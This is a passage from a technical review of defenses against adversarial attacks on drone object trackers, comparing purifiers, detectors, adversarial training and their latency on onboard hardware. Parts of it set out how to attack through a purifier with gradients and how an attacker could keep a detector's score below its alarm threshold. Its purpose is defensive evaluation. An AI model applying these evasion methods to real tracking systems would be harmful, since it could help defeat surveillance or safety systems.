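Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, took a different approach to training. Their purifier, AADN, is also a U-Net in front of a frozen SiamRPN++, but its output doesn't have to resemble the clean image. It only has to make the tracker give the correct box:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(z,\,D_\theta(x+\delta)),\,y\big).$$

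Here $D_\theta$ is the purifier with weights $\theta$, $f$ is the tracker, $z$ and $x$ are the template and search region, and $y$ is the correct output according to the true box.

The program computes a new perturbation $\delta$ for each training batch. It starts by adding random noise of up to 2.5 out of 255 to the image, passes the image through the purifier and the tracker, and takes one gradient step of 2.5 in the direction that increases the error, so $\delta$ can change a pixel value by up to 5. The program then adjusts the purifier to reduce the error on the perturbed image. The purifier therefore trains against attacks computed from its current weights, unlike the purifier by Jia, Li and colleagues, which trains against fixed attack methods.

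The paper tests AADN only on general benchmarks. Applying the purifier to the search region raised SiamRPN++'s precision on OTB100 under CSA from 49.1 to 76.6 percent, which is 85 percent of its clean value. LRR restored 98 percent of the clean value in a similar test. The two teams ran CSA separately, but it had almost the same effect on the undefended tracker in both tests, so LRR is probably the better defense against this attack.

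AADN also reduces accuracy more on clean video. Precision on OTB100 fell from 90.5 to 84.7 percent, and the tracker lost its target 76 percent more often on VOT2018. The losses were much smaller when AADN cleaned only the template, but that protects the tracker only if the attack changes the template. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that AADN's output differs enough from natural images that a cleaned search region doesn't match an uncleaned template well. In line with this, cleaning both gave slightly better results on clean video than cleaning the search region alone.

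This may also explain why AADN transfers poorly. Under IoU Attack, it raised SiamRPN++'s success score on OTB100 by 11.9 points. The same purifier raised the scores of SiamRPN, SiamMask and the anchor-free tracker OCEAN by only 1.9 to 2.7 points. The paper calls this excellent transferability but gives no clean scores for these trackers, so it is unclear how much of the damage AADN repaired. A purifier trained only to make SiamRPN++ produce the right box may learn adjustments that suit only that tracker. Training a purifier to match the clean image is safer if it has to work with several trackers.

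### Template guidance, diffusion and filters

*CMDN* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a purifier designed specifically for drone tracking. It rebuilds the frame with guidance from features of both the search region and the template. The template shows what the target looks like, which could help the purifier preserve a small target instead of smoothing it into the background, but the guidance may be misleading if the attacker has also altered the template. Yu and colleagues report that CMDN made a drone tracker more robust on three benchmarks and was also effective with trackers of other designs. Jia, Li and colleagues cite CMDN but compare their own purifier only with LRR and the other 2024 design, so there is no direct comparison of the two newest purifiers for drone tracking.

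Diffusion models can also clean images. They add random noise to an image and then remove it in small steps, which should remove the adversarial pattern too. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested DiffPure, a diffusion method from image classification, on OTB100. With 50 steps, it raised SiamRPN++'s precision under CSA from 47.2 to 84.3 percent, but under RTAA only from 32.7 to 54.2 percent. A single step was almost as good, at 83.5 and 52.3 percent, so more steps wouldn't have closed the gap to LRR.

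*Towards Effective and Efficient Adversarial Defense with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents DiffDf, a diffusion method made for tracking. Its training combines a pixel loss, a loss that keeps the image's meaning consistent, and a loss that compares the image's local structure with that of the clean image. The paper reports that DiffDf works well with trackers of different architectures, so DiffPure's weak result against RTAA doesn't rule out diffusion as a defense for trackers. However, DiffDf's losses address only the image and its meaning, not a tracker's score map or boxes.

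Some defenses use filters instead of a large trained network. A low-pass filter removes the finest detail, which may include much of an adversarial pattern. A wavelet filter splits the image into coarse and fine layers and cleans each separately. Non-local means replaces each pixel with an average over similar patches elsewhere in the image. Filters don't need examples of attacks, but they can't separate an adversarial pattern from real detail of the same size.

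That weakness may hardly matter for small targets. Their search regions are enlarged crops, so any detail finer than the original pixels must come from the enlargement or from an attacker. For a 16-pixel target, shrinking the search region back to its original 64 pixels and enlarging it again would remove most of that detail with little loss of accuracy. The same step would destroy real detail for a 100-pixel target.

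The resizing test on OTB100 gives this idea some support. When Chen, Ren and colleagues shrank images to 30 percent of their width and height, SiamRPN++'s precision under RTAA rose from 32.7 to 80.2 percent, but its precision on clean video fell from 91.4 to 82.7 percent. The loss on clean video should be smaller for targets that were already blurry, though no known study has tested this on aerial video. Shrinking the image would do little against an attacker who edits the camera's frame before the software enlarges it.

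### Transformer trackers and path inversion

Most of the evidence on purifiers comes from Siamese trackers, but the newest drone trackers are transformers. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested LRR with one general-purpose transformer tracker, ToMP-50. Under the RTAA attack, LRR raised the tracker's precision on UAV123 from 58.5 to 88.0 percent. This suggests that a purifier trained to match clean pixels can work with a very different tracker, but they tested only that attack.

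The purifier by Jia, Li and colleagues would need a new decision loss to train with a transformer tracker. Their current loss compares classification and regression maps, but STARK, their example of a transformer tracker, predicts two corners of the box directly. AVTrack's output maps would need another version of the loss. The pixel and feature losses could stay largely the same.

Mengjie Jia, that purifier's lead author, has since developed a separate defense for transformer trackers. The defense, described in Jia's doctoral dissertation, *Secure and robust UAV tracking systems* (2026), combines image reconstruction with a step that adjusts the search region. A purifier alone can't recover a target that an attack has pushed out of the search region, because even a perfect reconstruction of that region doesn't contain the target. Enlarging or shifting the region might bring the target back.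 Jia reports that the defense restores performance under diverse attacks and maintains accuracy on clean video. It doesn't appear to have been published as a separate paper yet.

No known study has tested a purifier against path inversion, the attack by Liang and colleagues that changes which layers a tracker runs. Jia, Li and colleagues tested only against Ad2Attack, CSA, SPARK and TAP, using three trackers without gates.

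A purifier for AVTrack could include the gates in its training. With $\ell_k$ as the weighted sum in gate $k$, an additional loss could be

$$L_{\text{gate}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lvert \ell_k^{r}-\ell_k^{o}\rvert,$$

which would push each gate toward its decision on the clean frame. Restoring the route could repair much of the damage, as it did when Liang and colleagues swapped AVTrack's routes. The reconstruction might not have to be perfect either, because AVTrack loses little accuracy under random noise. But what a purifier leaves behind isn't random, and even a faint remainder of the attack could flip a gate whose score is close to the threshold.

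## Defenses against an attacker who knows about them

Most published recovery rates for purifiers come from attacks computed on the tracker alone. A purifier is also a neural network, so an attacker who has a copy of it can instead treat the purifier and the tracker as one larger network and search for changes that mislead the combination. This defense-aware attack is known in the literature as an adaptive attack.

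### Attacking through the purifier

Let $D$ be the purifier, $f$ the tracker, $z$ the template, $x$ the search region and $L$ the tracker's error. An ordinary attack maximizes $L(f(z, x+\delta))$, and the purifier then alters the result. A defense-aware attack maximizes

$$L\big(f(z, D(x+\delta))\big).$$

By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to $\delta$ is

$$g = J_D^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat x}, \qquad \hat x = D(x+\delta),$$

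where the matrix $J_D$ describes how each pixel of the rebuilt image responds to each pixel of the input. Deep learning software computes $g$ automatically, with the same operation that it uses to train a purifier. The attacker then takes small steps and keeps every change within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\big).$$

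With a random starting point, this is projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of BIM.

The purifier turns a small change $\delta$ in its input into a change of roughly $J_D\delta$ in its output. Training on CSA makes $J_D\delta$ small for the patterns that CSA produces. Training can't make $J_D\delta$ small for every pattern, because the purifier would then erase the details that distinguish the target from its surroundings. Some patterns must get through, and recovery from four known attacks doesn't show how much damage these patterns could do.

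An attacker can adapt to the purifier without slowing the attack down. On SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, Chen, Ren and colleagues measured 215 milliseconds per frame for RTAA and 4 for CSA, which does its optimization in advance by training a generator. An attacker can retrain that generator against the purifier and tracker together, and the attack will still take 4 milliseconds per frame.

### What a sound test needs

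A gradient attack on the defended tracker needs derivatives through the purifier, the tracker and any resizing between them. Some defenses include steps that make these derivatives useless, such as rounding or adding random noise, so gradient attacks fail even if the defense is easy to fool. The tester has to replace rounding with a smooth approximation, and if the defense adds noise, average the derivatives over many runs. LRR selects a text description from a list, and this step also has no useful derivative. However, the choice depends only on the template, so it stays fixed while an attacker changes the search region. LRR also uses five frames, so a full test would optimize the changes to all five.

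The attack also needs enough steps, so a tester can add steps and new random starts until the tracker's score stops falling. The tester can then check the attack by raising the perturbation budget. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could paint over the target, so an attack that still fails at very large budgets must contain an error.

Running an attack for many steps isn't enough if it pursues the wrong goal. *ZeroPur* (2024) tested a purifier for image classifiers against an attack with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 8 out of 255. The attack tried both to fool the classifier and to defeat the purifier, and the weight between these goals ranged from 0 to 10,000. Higher weights reduced the purifier's benefit but made the attack less effective against the classifier without the purifier. The paper concludes that attackers have no reason to account for the defense, but an attacker who faces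 a purified classifier doesn't need to fool an unpurified one. Maximizing the error of the purifier and classifier together would have been a more direct test.

Black-box attacks provide another check on the derivatives. An attacker who sees only the predicted boxes has less information than one with full access, so the black-box attack should do less damage. If it does more, the derivatives are probably unreliable. Wu, Yu and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on this problem by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security".

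Finally, some attacks should be absent from the defense's training. They should also be hard to remove, unlike SPARK, which simple resizing disrupts.

### AADN against retrained attacks

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested their purifier, AADN, in this way. They joined it to SiamRPN++ and retrained two attack generators, CSA and DFA, on the combined network. DFA (diminishing-feature attack) makes the target's features resemble those of the background. They also adapted IoU Attack, the black-box method. The table shows success scores on OTB100 in percent. The tracker's clean score without AADN is 69.5.

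| Attack | Image cleaned | No purifier | AADN, ordinary attack | AADN, defense-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | Template | 52.7 | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| CSA | Search region | 34.9 | 56.1 | 46.1 |
| CSA | Both | 32.4 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| DFA | Template | 46.7 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
| DFA | Search region | 33.6 | 56.0 | 48.6 |
| DFA | Both | 35.5 | 55.5 | 42.4 |
| IoU Attack | Search region | 49.9 | 61.8 | 62.7 |

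The scores without a purifier differ between rows, so each attack apparently changed the same image or images that AADN cleaned.

Ordinary CSA on the search region lowered the tracker's score by 34.6 points, and AADN restored 21.2 of them, or 61 percent. Against retrained CSA, AADN restored only 32 percent. When CSA altered both the template and the search region, retraining it reduced the share AADN restored from 63 to 21 percent. The results on LaSOT are similar, with AADN repairing 57 percent of the damage from ordinary CSA on the search region and 26 percent from the retrained version. AADN remained much more effective against retrained CSA when cleaning the template, perhaps because altering a single image gives the attacker fewer options.

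Wu, Yu and colleagues conclude that AADN remains effective, and it does still help, but these tests probably understate what an informed attacker could do. A generator has to produce each perturbation in one pass, while RTAA or PGD could optimize the perturbation for each frame through AADN. The paper includes neither, and it gives no perturbation budget for the attacks in these tests.

The defense-aware version of IoU Attack failed against the tracker with AADN, but this isn't evidence that AADN is strong. The tracker scored 43.2 percent on LaSOT under attack, exactly its score on clean video. On VOT2018, its expected average overlap, which combines overlap and failures, was higher under attack (0.334) than on clean video (0.245). The attack was weak because, as Wu, Yu and colleagues explain, it often reuses old perturbations instead of computing new ones.

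Another odd result may be a copying error. Under defense-aware CSA on the search region, the paper's failure measure on VOT2018 rose from 1.147 without AADN to 1.573 with it. Wu, Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the tracker may lose its target more often. But the table pairs 1.147 with an expected average overlap of 0.069, while CSA on the template has a higher failure measure, 2.145, despite a much better overlap of 0.123. DFA shows a more plausible pattern, with more failures where the overlap is lower. If the two CSA failure values were swapped, AADN reduced the failure measure for the search-region attack from 2.145 to 1.573.

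### Defenses without such a test

AADN's tests used only general video. CMDN, a purifier for drone trackers by Yu and colleagues, is the only defense with a reported defense-aware test that probably used aerial video. According to the paper's abstract, CMDN also helped in that test, but the abstract doesn't name the attacks or give budgets or scores, so it doesn't show whether CMDN loses as much of its benefit as AADN does.

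The purifiers with the most detailed results on aerial video have no results against defense-aware attacks. Jia, Li and colleagues didn't optimize any of their four attacks against their 2025 purifier. Jia, Li and Yuan trained and tested their 2024 purifier only on Ad2Attack and their own variant of it. The main results for LRR, which cover UAV123, don't include a defense-aware test either.

Jia, Ma and colleagues also have no results against an attacker who knows about the defense they published with RTAA. The defense runs the attack's calculation in reverse, estimating a perturbation from the tracker's derivatives and subtracting it from the frame. On UAV123, it restored SiamRPN++ to 55 percent of its clean success score under RTAA. However, the team chose some of the settings separately for different attacks, which assumes that the defender knows the attacker's method. When Chen, Ren and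 colleagues reran the defense on UAV123, it lowered precision under two other attacks, from 46.5 to 41.4 percent under CSA and from 70.5 to 57.0 percent under IoU Attack.

### Detecting an attack

A drone could also raise an alarm when a frame looks manipulated. Jia, Li and Yuan built a detector that runs alongside their purifier and compares three images:

1. The input frame, which may or may not contain an attack.
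2. The purifier's rebuilt version of that frame.
3. A reference image, which a second U-Net produces by adding an attack pattern to the rebuilt version.

A clean input should resemble the rebuilt version more than the reference, and an attacked input should do the opposite. The detector passes all three images through the first layer of a ResNet-50 and compares their features with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs. Let $s_1$ be the input's similarity to the rebuilt version and $s_2$ its similarity to the reference.

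Raising an alarm whenever $s_2 > s_1$ would cause too many false alarms. On the validation videos, both similarities were above 0.9 for 89 percent of clean frames, and the reference was often closer by a tiny margin, averaging 0.01. The simple rule would have flagged roughly 30 percent of clean frames. The team therefore kept it only for frames where at least one similarity is 0.9 or lower. When both are higher, the detector raises an alarm only if

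$$s_2 - s_1 \ge 0.04.$$

On three aerial benchmarks, Jia, Li and Yuan report a detection rate of 98.9 percent and a false positive rate of 4.23 percent. The detection rate counts only successful attacks, which they define as those that lower the IoU by at least 10 percent compared with the tracker's clean prediction. Of all attacked frames, the detector flagged about 93 percent on average, with a range of 87.8 to 95.8 percent depending on the attack and benchmark.

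This definition leaves out the start of a slow drift, when an alarm would be most useful. If the clean prediction was perfect, a box on a target 100 pixels wide can move 5 pixels sideways before its IoU falls by 10 percent. On a target 16 pixels wide, a shift of less than 1 pixel causes the same drop.

The false positive rate is high for video. At 30 frames per second, a detector that judges every frame alone would raise

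$$30 \times 0.0423 \approx 1.3$$

false alarms per second, or about 760 in a ten-minute flight. If 1 percent of frames contained an attack, fewer than one alarm in five would be real. A drone that stopped following its target at every alarm would be useless.

Voting over several frames could help. Suppose the drone groups frames in fives and reacts only if at least three in a group trigger the detector. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of a false alarm in one group would be

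$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.0423^{\,i}\,(1-0.0423)^{5-i}\approx 0.0007.$$

With six groups per second, that is one false alarm about every four minutes. If the detector catches 93 percent of attacked frames, the same rule would catch 99.7 percent of attacked groups. The alarm would come within 0.17 seconds of the start of a group, which is short compared with the 25 or more frames that path inversion needed on average to push AVTrack's IoU below 0.5.

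However, errors in neighboring frames are unlikely to be independent, because a texture that confuses the detector in one frame will probably still be there in the next. If false alarms came in runs of 30 frames, a run would occur about every 24 seconds, and voting over five frames would remove almost none of the false alarms. Jia, Li and Yuan don't report how false alarms cluster, so the benefit of voting on real video is unknown.

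The team also trained and tested the detector on the same two attacks, and did not try to evade it. An attacker could include $s_2 - s_1$ in the attack's loss to keep the difference below 0.04. On validation frames where both similarities were above 0.9, attacks produced an average difference of 0.05, so a small reduction might be enough. A similar adjustment to FlyTrap's umbrella pattern avoided nearly all of PercepGuard's alarms.

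### Training the tracker itself

Like AADN's training, adversarial training usually searches for damaging perturbations and then reduces the errors they cause, but it adjusts the tracker's weights instead of a purifier's.

Retraining a tracker to resist attacks adds work only before the flight. The retrained tracker has the same layers and performs the same operations on each frame with different weights, although in a layer-skipping tracker the new weights could also change how many layers run. But engineers have to retrain every tracker they want to protect, while one purifier can sometimes serve several.

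Chen, Ren and colleagues compared three versions of adversarial training on aerial video. They further trained two SiamRPN++ trackers on a mix of clean images and images attacked with FGSM, PGD or CSA. The table shows precision on UAV123 in percent.

| Backbone | Attack in training | No attack | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 79.5 | 41.2 | 70.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
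| ResNet-50 | FGSM | 77.4 | 48.9 | 72.5 | 44.9 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 79.4 | 55.6 | 74.0 | 68.8 | 37.0 |
| ResNet-50 | CSA | 76.8 | 43.2 | 70.6 | 74.2 | 34.5 |
| MobileNet | None | 80.3 | 39.3 | 66.2 | 42.2 | 22.5 |
| MobileNet | FGSM | 78.4 | 39.3 | 67.1 | 64.1 | 21.6 |
| MobileNet | PGD | 77.9 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 71.3 | 18.7 |
| MobileNet | CSA | 74.8 | 43.4 | 56.4 | 70.9 | 14.8 |

PGD training worked best with ResNet-50. It barely reduced performance on clean video and raised precision by 14 points under RTAA and 22 under CSA, although neither attack was in the training data. With MobileNet, the smaller backbone, PGD training helped against CSA but slightly lowered precision under RTAA. This result is discouraging for drones, which need small networks, but two backbones are too few to establish a pattern.

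LRR reached 76 to 82 percent under the same attacks with both backbones, but the comparison may be unfair to adversarial training. RTAA and SPARK compute derivatives while the tracker runs. If Chen, Ren and colleagues ran them on the retrained trackers, the attacks were already optimized against adversarial training, because that defense is part of the tracker's weights. The attacks used to test LRR were computed without it, so a fair comparison would also optimize RTAA and SPARK through LRR.

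The same doubt applies to the experiments by Jia, Ma and colleagues. On OTB100, RTAA with a budget of 10 lowered SiamRPN++'s success score from 69.5 to 3.8 percent. Adversarial training raised it to 26.8 percent, Gaussian blur to 34.0 and their own defense to 41.3. Blurring the image seems unlikely to be a better defense than retraining the tracker, and it may have done well only because the attack wasn't optimized with the blur in place. The paper gives no clean score for the retrained tracker, so readers can't tell how much accuracy it lost, if any, on unattacked video.

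### The cost on clean video

In Chen, Ren and colleagues' tests on UAV123, adversarial training lowered clean precision by 0.1 to 2.7 points with ResNet-50 and by 1.9 to 5.5 points with MobileNet. On OTB100, the ResNet-50 version lost 6.3 to 9.6 points. Jia, Li and colleagues argue against adversarial training partly because it can reduce clean accuracy, but SiamRPN++ lost 1.7 points on UAV123 with their own purifier, a drop within the range for adversarial training with ResNet-50 on that dataset.

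*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarizes a common explanation for this loss. Networks rely partly on features that are useful on clean images but change easily under small perturbations. Adversarial training makes the network depend less on these features, so it also loses some useful information.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that recognize a location by comparing image features, much as a Siamese tracker compares a template with a search region. After three rounds of ordinary adversarial training, two such networks lost 9.5 and 6.9 points of clean accuracy, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 points under the paper's own method, ARAFT. At their most robust, the ARAFT-trained networks reached 47.3 and 55.3 percent accuracy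 under attack and lost less than 5 points of clean accuracy. Ordinary training eventually reached slightly higher accuracy under attack, but by then the networks had lost at least 13 points of clean accuracy.

A similar improvement may be possible for trackers. In *Improving adversarial robustness of visual trackers via feature regularized adversarial training*, Wu, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that a perturbation separates an attacked image's features from the clean image's at several layers of the network. They add a loss that brings the two sets of features closer together. According to the Chinese abstract, this loss also guides the search for perturbations during training. The team is at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, where researchers also developed AADN and CMDN. It now criticizes existing defenses because preprocessing adds computation and because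 they protect poorly against attackers who know about them.

They report that the method outperforms the other defenses tested under defense-aware attacks, with limited losses on clean video and better transfer to trackers of other designs. The abstract gives no scores, so the size of these gains is unclear. None of the tracking benchmarks in the paper's references (OTB100, VOT2018 and LaSOT) is specific to drones. No known study has applied the method to a tracker built for drones, such as SiamAPN or AVTrack, and then attacked the retrained tracker on aerial video.

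## What a purifier costs on a drone's processor

A purifier slows tracking because it is a second network that has to finish before the tracker can start. On a drone with a Jetson AGX Xavier, Jia, Li and colleagues measured 40 frames per second for SiamRPN++ alone and 12 with their purifier. Retraining a tracker to resist attacks normally doesn't slow it down.

### An extra 58 milliseconds per frame

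At 40 frames per second, each frame takes 25 milliseconds. At 12, it takes about 83. The purifier therefore adds 58 milliseconds, and

$$\frac{83.3-25}{25}=233\%,$$

which is the overhead given in the paper. Jia, Li and colleagues give a similar figure for LRR, 243 percent, but don't name the hardware behind it. On top of the same 25 milliseconds, that would be an extra 61.

The purifier always processes an image of 512 by 512 pixels, so it should add about the same delay to any tracker. The relative slowdown is therefore larger for faster trackers. For a tracker that needs only 10 milliseconds per frame, the overhead would be 583 percent. AVTrack runs at 42.3 frames per second on the same type of board, and the purifier would bring it down to about 12, the same as SiamRPN++. Even a tracker that took no time would reach only 17 frames per second, so the purifier would cancel most of the speed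 gained by designing lightweight trackers.

The percentage also depends on the tracker's original speed, and measurements of SiamRPN++'s speed differ widely. In *PVT++*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran it on the same type of board at about 6 frames per second with ResNet-50 and 22 with MobileNet. At 6 frames per second, an extra 58 milliseconds would add only 35 percent to the time per frame. Jia, Li and colleagues trained their purifier with the ResNet-50 version but don't say which version they used in flight. A smaller backbone or faster software could explain their 40 frames per second. The added milliseconds are therefore a better measure of the purifier's computational load than the percentage.

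### What the other speed figures include

Yu and colleagues report that CMDN, their purifier for drone tracking, runs at 27 frames per second, or 37 milliseconds per frame, on a Jetson Orin with 16 GB of memory in 25-watt mode. It is unclear from the abstract whether this includes the tracker. If it doesn't, a tracker that takes another 25 milliseconds per frame would lower the speed to 16 frames per second.

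Wu, Yu and colleagues report that AADN adds 5 milliseconds per frame to the tracker's own processing time. SiamRPN++ took 9.35 milliseconds per frame alone and 14.29 with AADN cleaning the search region, a 53 percent increase. Cleaning the template added just 0.27 milliseconds per frame because it is done only once per video.

| Defense | Hardware | Purifier's input | Reported speed | Tracker included |
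|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia, Li and colleagues | Jetson AGX Xavier, 32 GB | 512 × 512 | 12 frames per second | Yes |
| CMDN | Jetson Orin, 16 GB, 25-watt mode | Not in the abstract | 27 frames per second | Unclear |
| AADN, search region | Not named; training used an RTX 3090 | 256 × 256, judging by the network's name | 70 frames per second, or 4.94 ms added | In the 70, not in the 4.94 |

These figures don't show which purifier is fastest, because AADN's timing almost certainly comes from a desktop machine and the two Jetson boards belong to different generations. Fu and colleagues list a peak of 32 trillion operations per second for the Xavier and 2,496 trillion for an A100 server card. The abstract of *Towards Effective and Efficient Adversarial Defense* reports that DiffDf, the diffusion defense for trackers, runs at over 30 frames per second, but it doesn't name the hardware.

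Neither Jia, Li and colleagues nor Wu, Yu and colleagues report their purifiers' memory use, power draw, energy per frame or effect on the board's temperature. The 25 watts given for CMDN is the board's power limit, not a measurement. At that limit, each frame would use about 0.9 joules.

With a camera that delivers 30 frames per second, SiamRPN++ alone keeps the Xavier's processor busy, by a rough estimate, for 25 of every 33 milliseconds, or 75 percent of the time. With the purifier, the estimate rises to 100 percent. Constant load heats the board, which may then slow down, so a short test can overstate how fast the tracker runs during a long flight.

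### Skipped frames and late boxes

If the camera records 30 frames per second and the system processes 12, taking the newest frame each time it finishes one, it processes frames 0, 2, 5, 7, 10 and so on. Suppose the target moves 15 pixels per frame, as it would in the earlier example when the camera turns at about 35 degrees per second. The target then moves 30 or 45 pixels between updates. The search region for a 16-pixel target ends 32 pixels from the last predicted position, so the tracker loses this target at the first 45-pixel jump. It would keep a 100-pixel target, because the search region would be larger.

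Even if the tracker finds the target in every frame it processes, its boxes arrive late. The box for frame 2 is ready only when frame 5 arrives, and it remains the newest box until the next one is finished. At any new frame, the latest box is three to five frames old and 45 to 75 pixels behind the target, so every frame is a miss under the usual 20-pixel threshold. Without the purifier, the latest box would be one frame old and 15 pixels behind, and every frame would be a hit.

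Ordinary benchmarks measure the effect of skipped frames but not of boxes that arrive late. Liang and colleagues found that AVTrack lost only 1.6 points of precision on UAV123 at 10 frames per second, where two out of three frames are missing. But the benchmark compares each box with the frame it was computed from, however long the computation takes. On a drone, the target keeps moving during that time.

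A second processor would help more with skipped frames than with late boxes. If one processor cleaned a new frame while the other ran the tracker on the previous one, the system could deliver a box every 58 milliseconds instead of every 83, but each box would still take 83 milliseconds to compute. The purifier would also have to start before the tracker's latest box was ready, so it would have to crop the search region using an older box or clean a larger area.

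### Accuracy when the delay counts

*Predictive Visual Tracking* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces a drone tracking benchmark that accounts for processing delay. The video keeps running while the tracker computes, and at each new frame the benchmark compares the target's true box with the latest box the tracker has finished computing. Even a tracker that runs faster than the camera's frame rate is always one frame late.

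That rule can't distinguish between trackers that are all faster than the camera. In *PVT++*, Li, Huang and colleagues therefore added a permitted delay $\sigma$, a fraction of the time between two frames. A tracker that takes 25 milliseconds needs a $\sigma$ of at least 0.75 for its box to count as current. If a purifier added 5 milliseconds, the tracker would need 0.9, but the original rule would not penalize the extra time.

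Both methods also predict where the target will be. The 2021 method uses two Kalman filters, which estimate the target's position and speed from past boxes. The first filter moves the search region before the tracker runs, to make up for skipped frames. The second moves the tracker's output box forward, to make up for the processing delay. Such filters run at about 500 frames per second on a cheap CPU, so they add little delay. PVT++ instead trains a small network that can also use the tracker's image features.

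Li, Huang and colleagues tested SiamMask on a Xavier, where it ran at about 12 to 14 frames per second. SiamRPN++ runs at a similar speed with the purifier, so these results give some idea of how much the purifier's delay could reduce precision. The table shows precision in percent. The scores without delay come from Jia, Li and colleagues, who ran SiamMask without their purifier.

| Benchmark | No delay | Delay counted | With two Kalman filters | With PVT++ |
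|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV123 | 79.0 | 63.9 | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| UAVDT | 80.3 | 70.3 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| DTB70 | – | 31.3 | 50.4 | 46.3 |

The delay lowered SiamMask's score by about 15 points on UAV123 and 10 on UAVDT. Skipped frames alone lowered AVTrack's score by 1.6 points on UAV123, which suggests that most of the loss comes from late results, although the comparison involves two different trackers. Prediction recovered much of the loss. On DTB70, where the drone moves a lot, the simpler Kalman filters did better than PVT++.

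These losses are much larger than the 1.7 points of precision that SiamRPN++ lost on clean UAV123 video because of the purifier's changes to the images. The purifier would not be responsible for all of the 15 points, because even without it, a tracker running at 40 frames per second is one frame late. But even half of that loss would weaken the case for running a purifier all the time. If delay is ignored, the purifier improved SiamAPN's average precision on UAV123 when SPARK attacked more than 9 percent of the video. If delay lowered precision by 15 points on both clean and attacked video, that threshold would rise to about 45 percent.

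An attacker could also exploit the prediction. Neither team designed its predictor with an attacker in mind. Suppose an attack moves the box 10 pixels to the left between two updates that are 2.5 frames apart. A predictor that uses these boxes without checking them calculates a speed of 4 pixels per frame. If the latest box is four frames old, the predictor moves it another 16 pixels to the left.

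A recorded video can't show how the delay affects the flight. *Towards 360° Embodied UAV Tracking Without Turning* (2026) describes simulations in which the drone keeps following its last velocity command while the network computes and the target keeps moving. One version counts only the network's computing time, to approximate a drone that does its own processing. Running that version with a delay of 25 milliseconds (without the purifier) and then 83 milliseconds (with it) would show how much worse the drone follows its target with the purifier. At 10 meters per second, the drone would fly about 0.6 meters farther on an old command during the extra 58 milliseconds.

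The total delay should also include the time to get a frame from the camera. *FlyPose* (2026), a system that recognizes people's poses from a drone, measured 20 milliseconds from frame acquisition to result on a Jetson Orin AGX in flight. At 25 frames per second, that leaves 20 milliseconds for everything else, including tracking, which is too little for a purifier as slow as the one on the Xavier.

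### Smaller images and fewer steps

The easiest way to save time is probably to shrink the purifier's input. The 512-pixel input also has to work for long-term tracking, where search regions can be up to 831 pixels wide. For SiamRPN++'s normal search region, a 256-by-256-pixel input would keep all the detail with a quarter of the pixels. If the purifier's time fell in proportion, it would add about 15 milliseconds instead of 58, and the system would reach 25 frames per second. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a processor uses its parallel units less efficiently on small images.

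The smaller purifier would suit fewer trackers. It would have to shrink SiamAPN's 287-pixel search region slightly and an 831-pixel region to less than a third of its width, which would remove real detail. The purifier would also need retraining and new tests against attacks, because its filters would cover a different share of the image.

Diffusion purifiers can save time by taking fewer steps. *LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary diffusion purifiers take hundreds of milliseconds per image on a standard mobile device. The paper's purifier adds noise in two steps and removes it in a single pass through a generator. On a Jetson Orin Nano, it took about a tenth as long as diffusion purifiers and half as long as earlier generator-based ones, with slightly better accuracy and robustness.

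However, the LightPure tests used small images from two classification datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. A search region of 255 by 255 pixels has about 64 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image. LightPure's speed and robustness may not hold for tracking, where the purifier also has to preserve the target's exact position and edges.

Larger images take longer to purify. On a server GPU, the one-step diffusion purifier in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) took 0.1 seconds for an ImageNet image and 0.5 seconds for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The paper suggests using it for video, but a camera at 30 frames per second delivers three frames in 0.1 seconds. The method is also deterministic, so an attacker can compute derivatives through it without averaging over many random runs.

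### A comparison with night tracking

Drones that track at night also need a network that removes camera noise in real time. *Conditional Generative Denoiser for Nighttime UAV Tracking* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents CGDenoiser, built for search regions of 287 by 287 pixels. It ran at 30 frames per second on an RTX 3060, a desktop graphics card, while the next-best denoiser ran at 5.2.

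Much of CGDenoiser's speed comes from working at a quarter of the image's width and height. Some of its layers move neighboring pixels into extra channels, which makes the grid smaller without discarding information. The network then estimates the noise and subtracts it from the full-size image, so the target's fine detail doesn't have to pass through the small grid. A purifier could work the same way, but adversarial noise, unlike camera noise, is chosen by an attacker, who could look for a pattern that the smaller grid represents poorly.

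Even this fast denoiser takes 33 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, before the tracker runs. In the flight tests, the drone sent its video over Wi-Fi to a ground station, which ran the networks on an RTX 3060 and sent back control commands. Running the purifier on the ground would spare the drone's processor, and the purifier could also remove changes an attacker makes to the video during transmission. But the drone would then depend on the wireless link to keep following its target, and transmission would add delay.

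### Lower precision, pruning and compiled inference

Neural networks usually store numbers in 32 bits. Using 16 or 8 bits saves memory and often time, but the rounding could weaken a purifier, which has to recognize faint patterns. If an 8-bit network covers values from −1 to 1 in 256 steps, each step corresponds to one brightness level on the 0–255 scale. SPARK changed pixel values by about one level on average, so rounding errors could be as large as the pattern the purifier is meant to remove. Rounding could also make an 8-bit purifier seem more robust to gradient attacks than it is.

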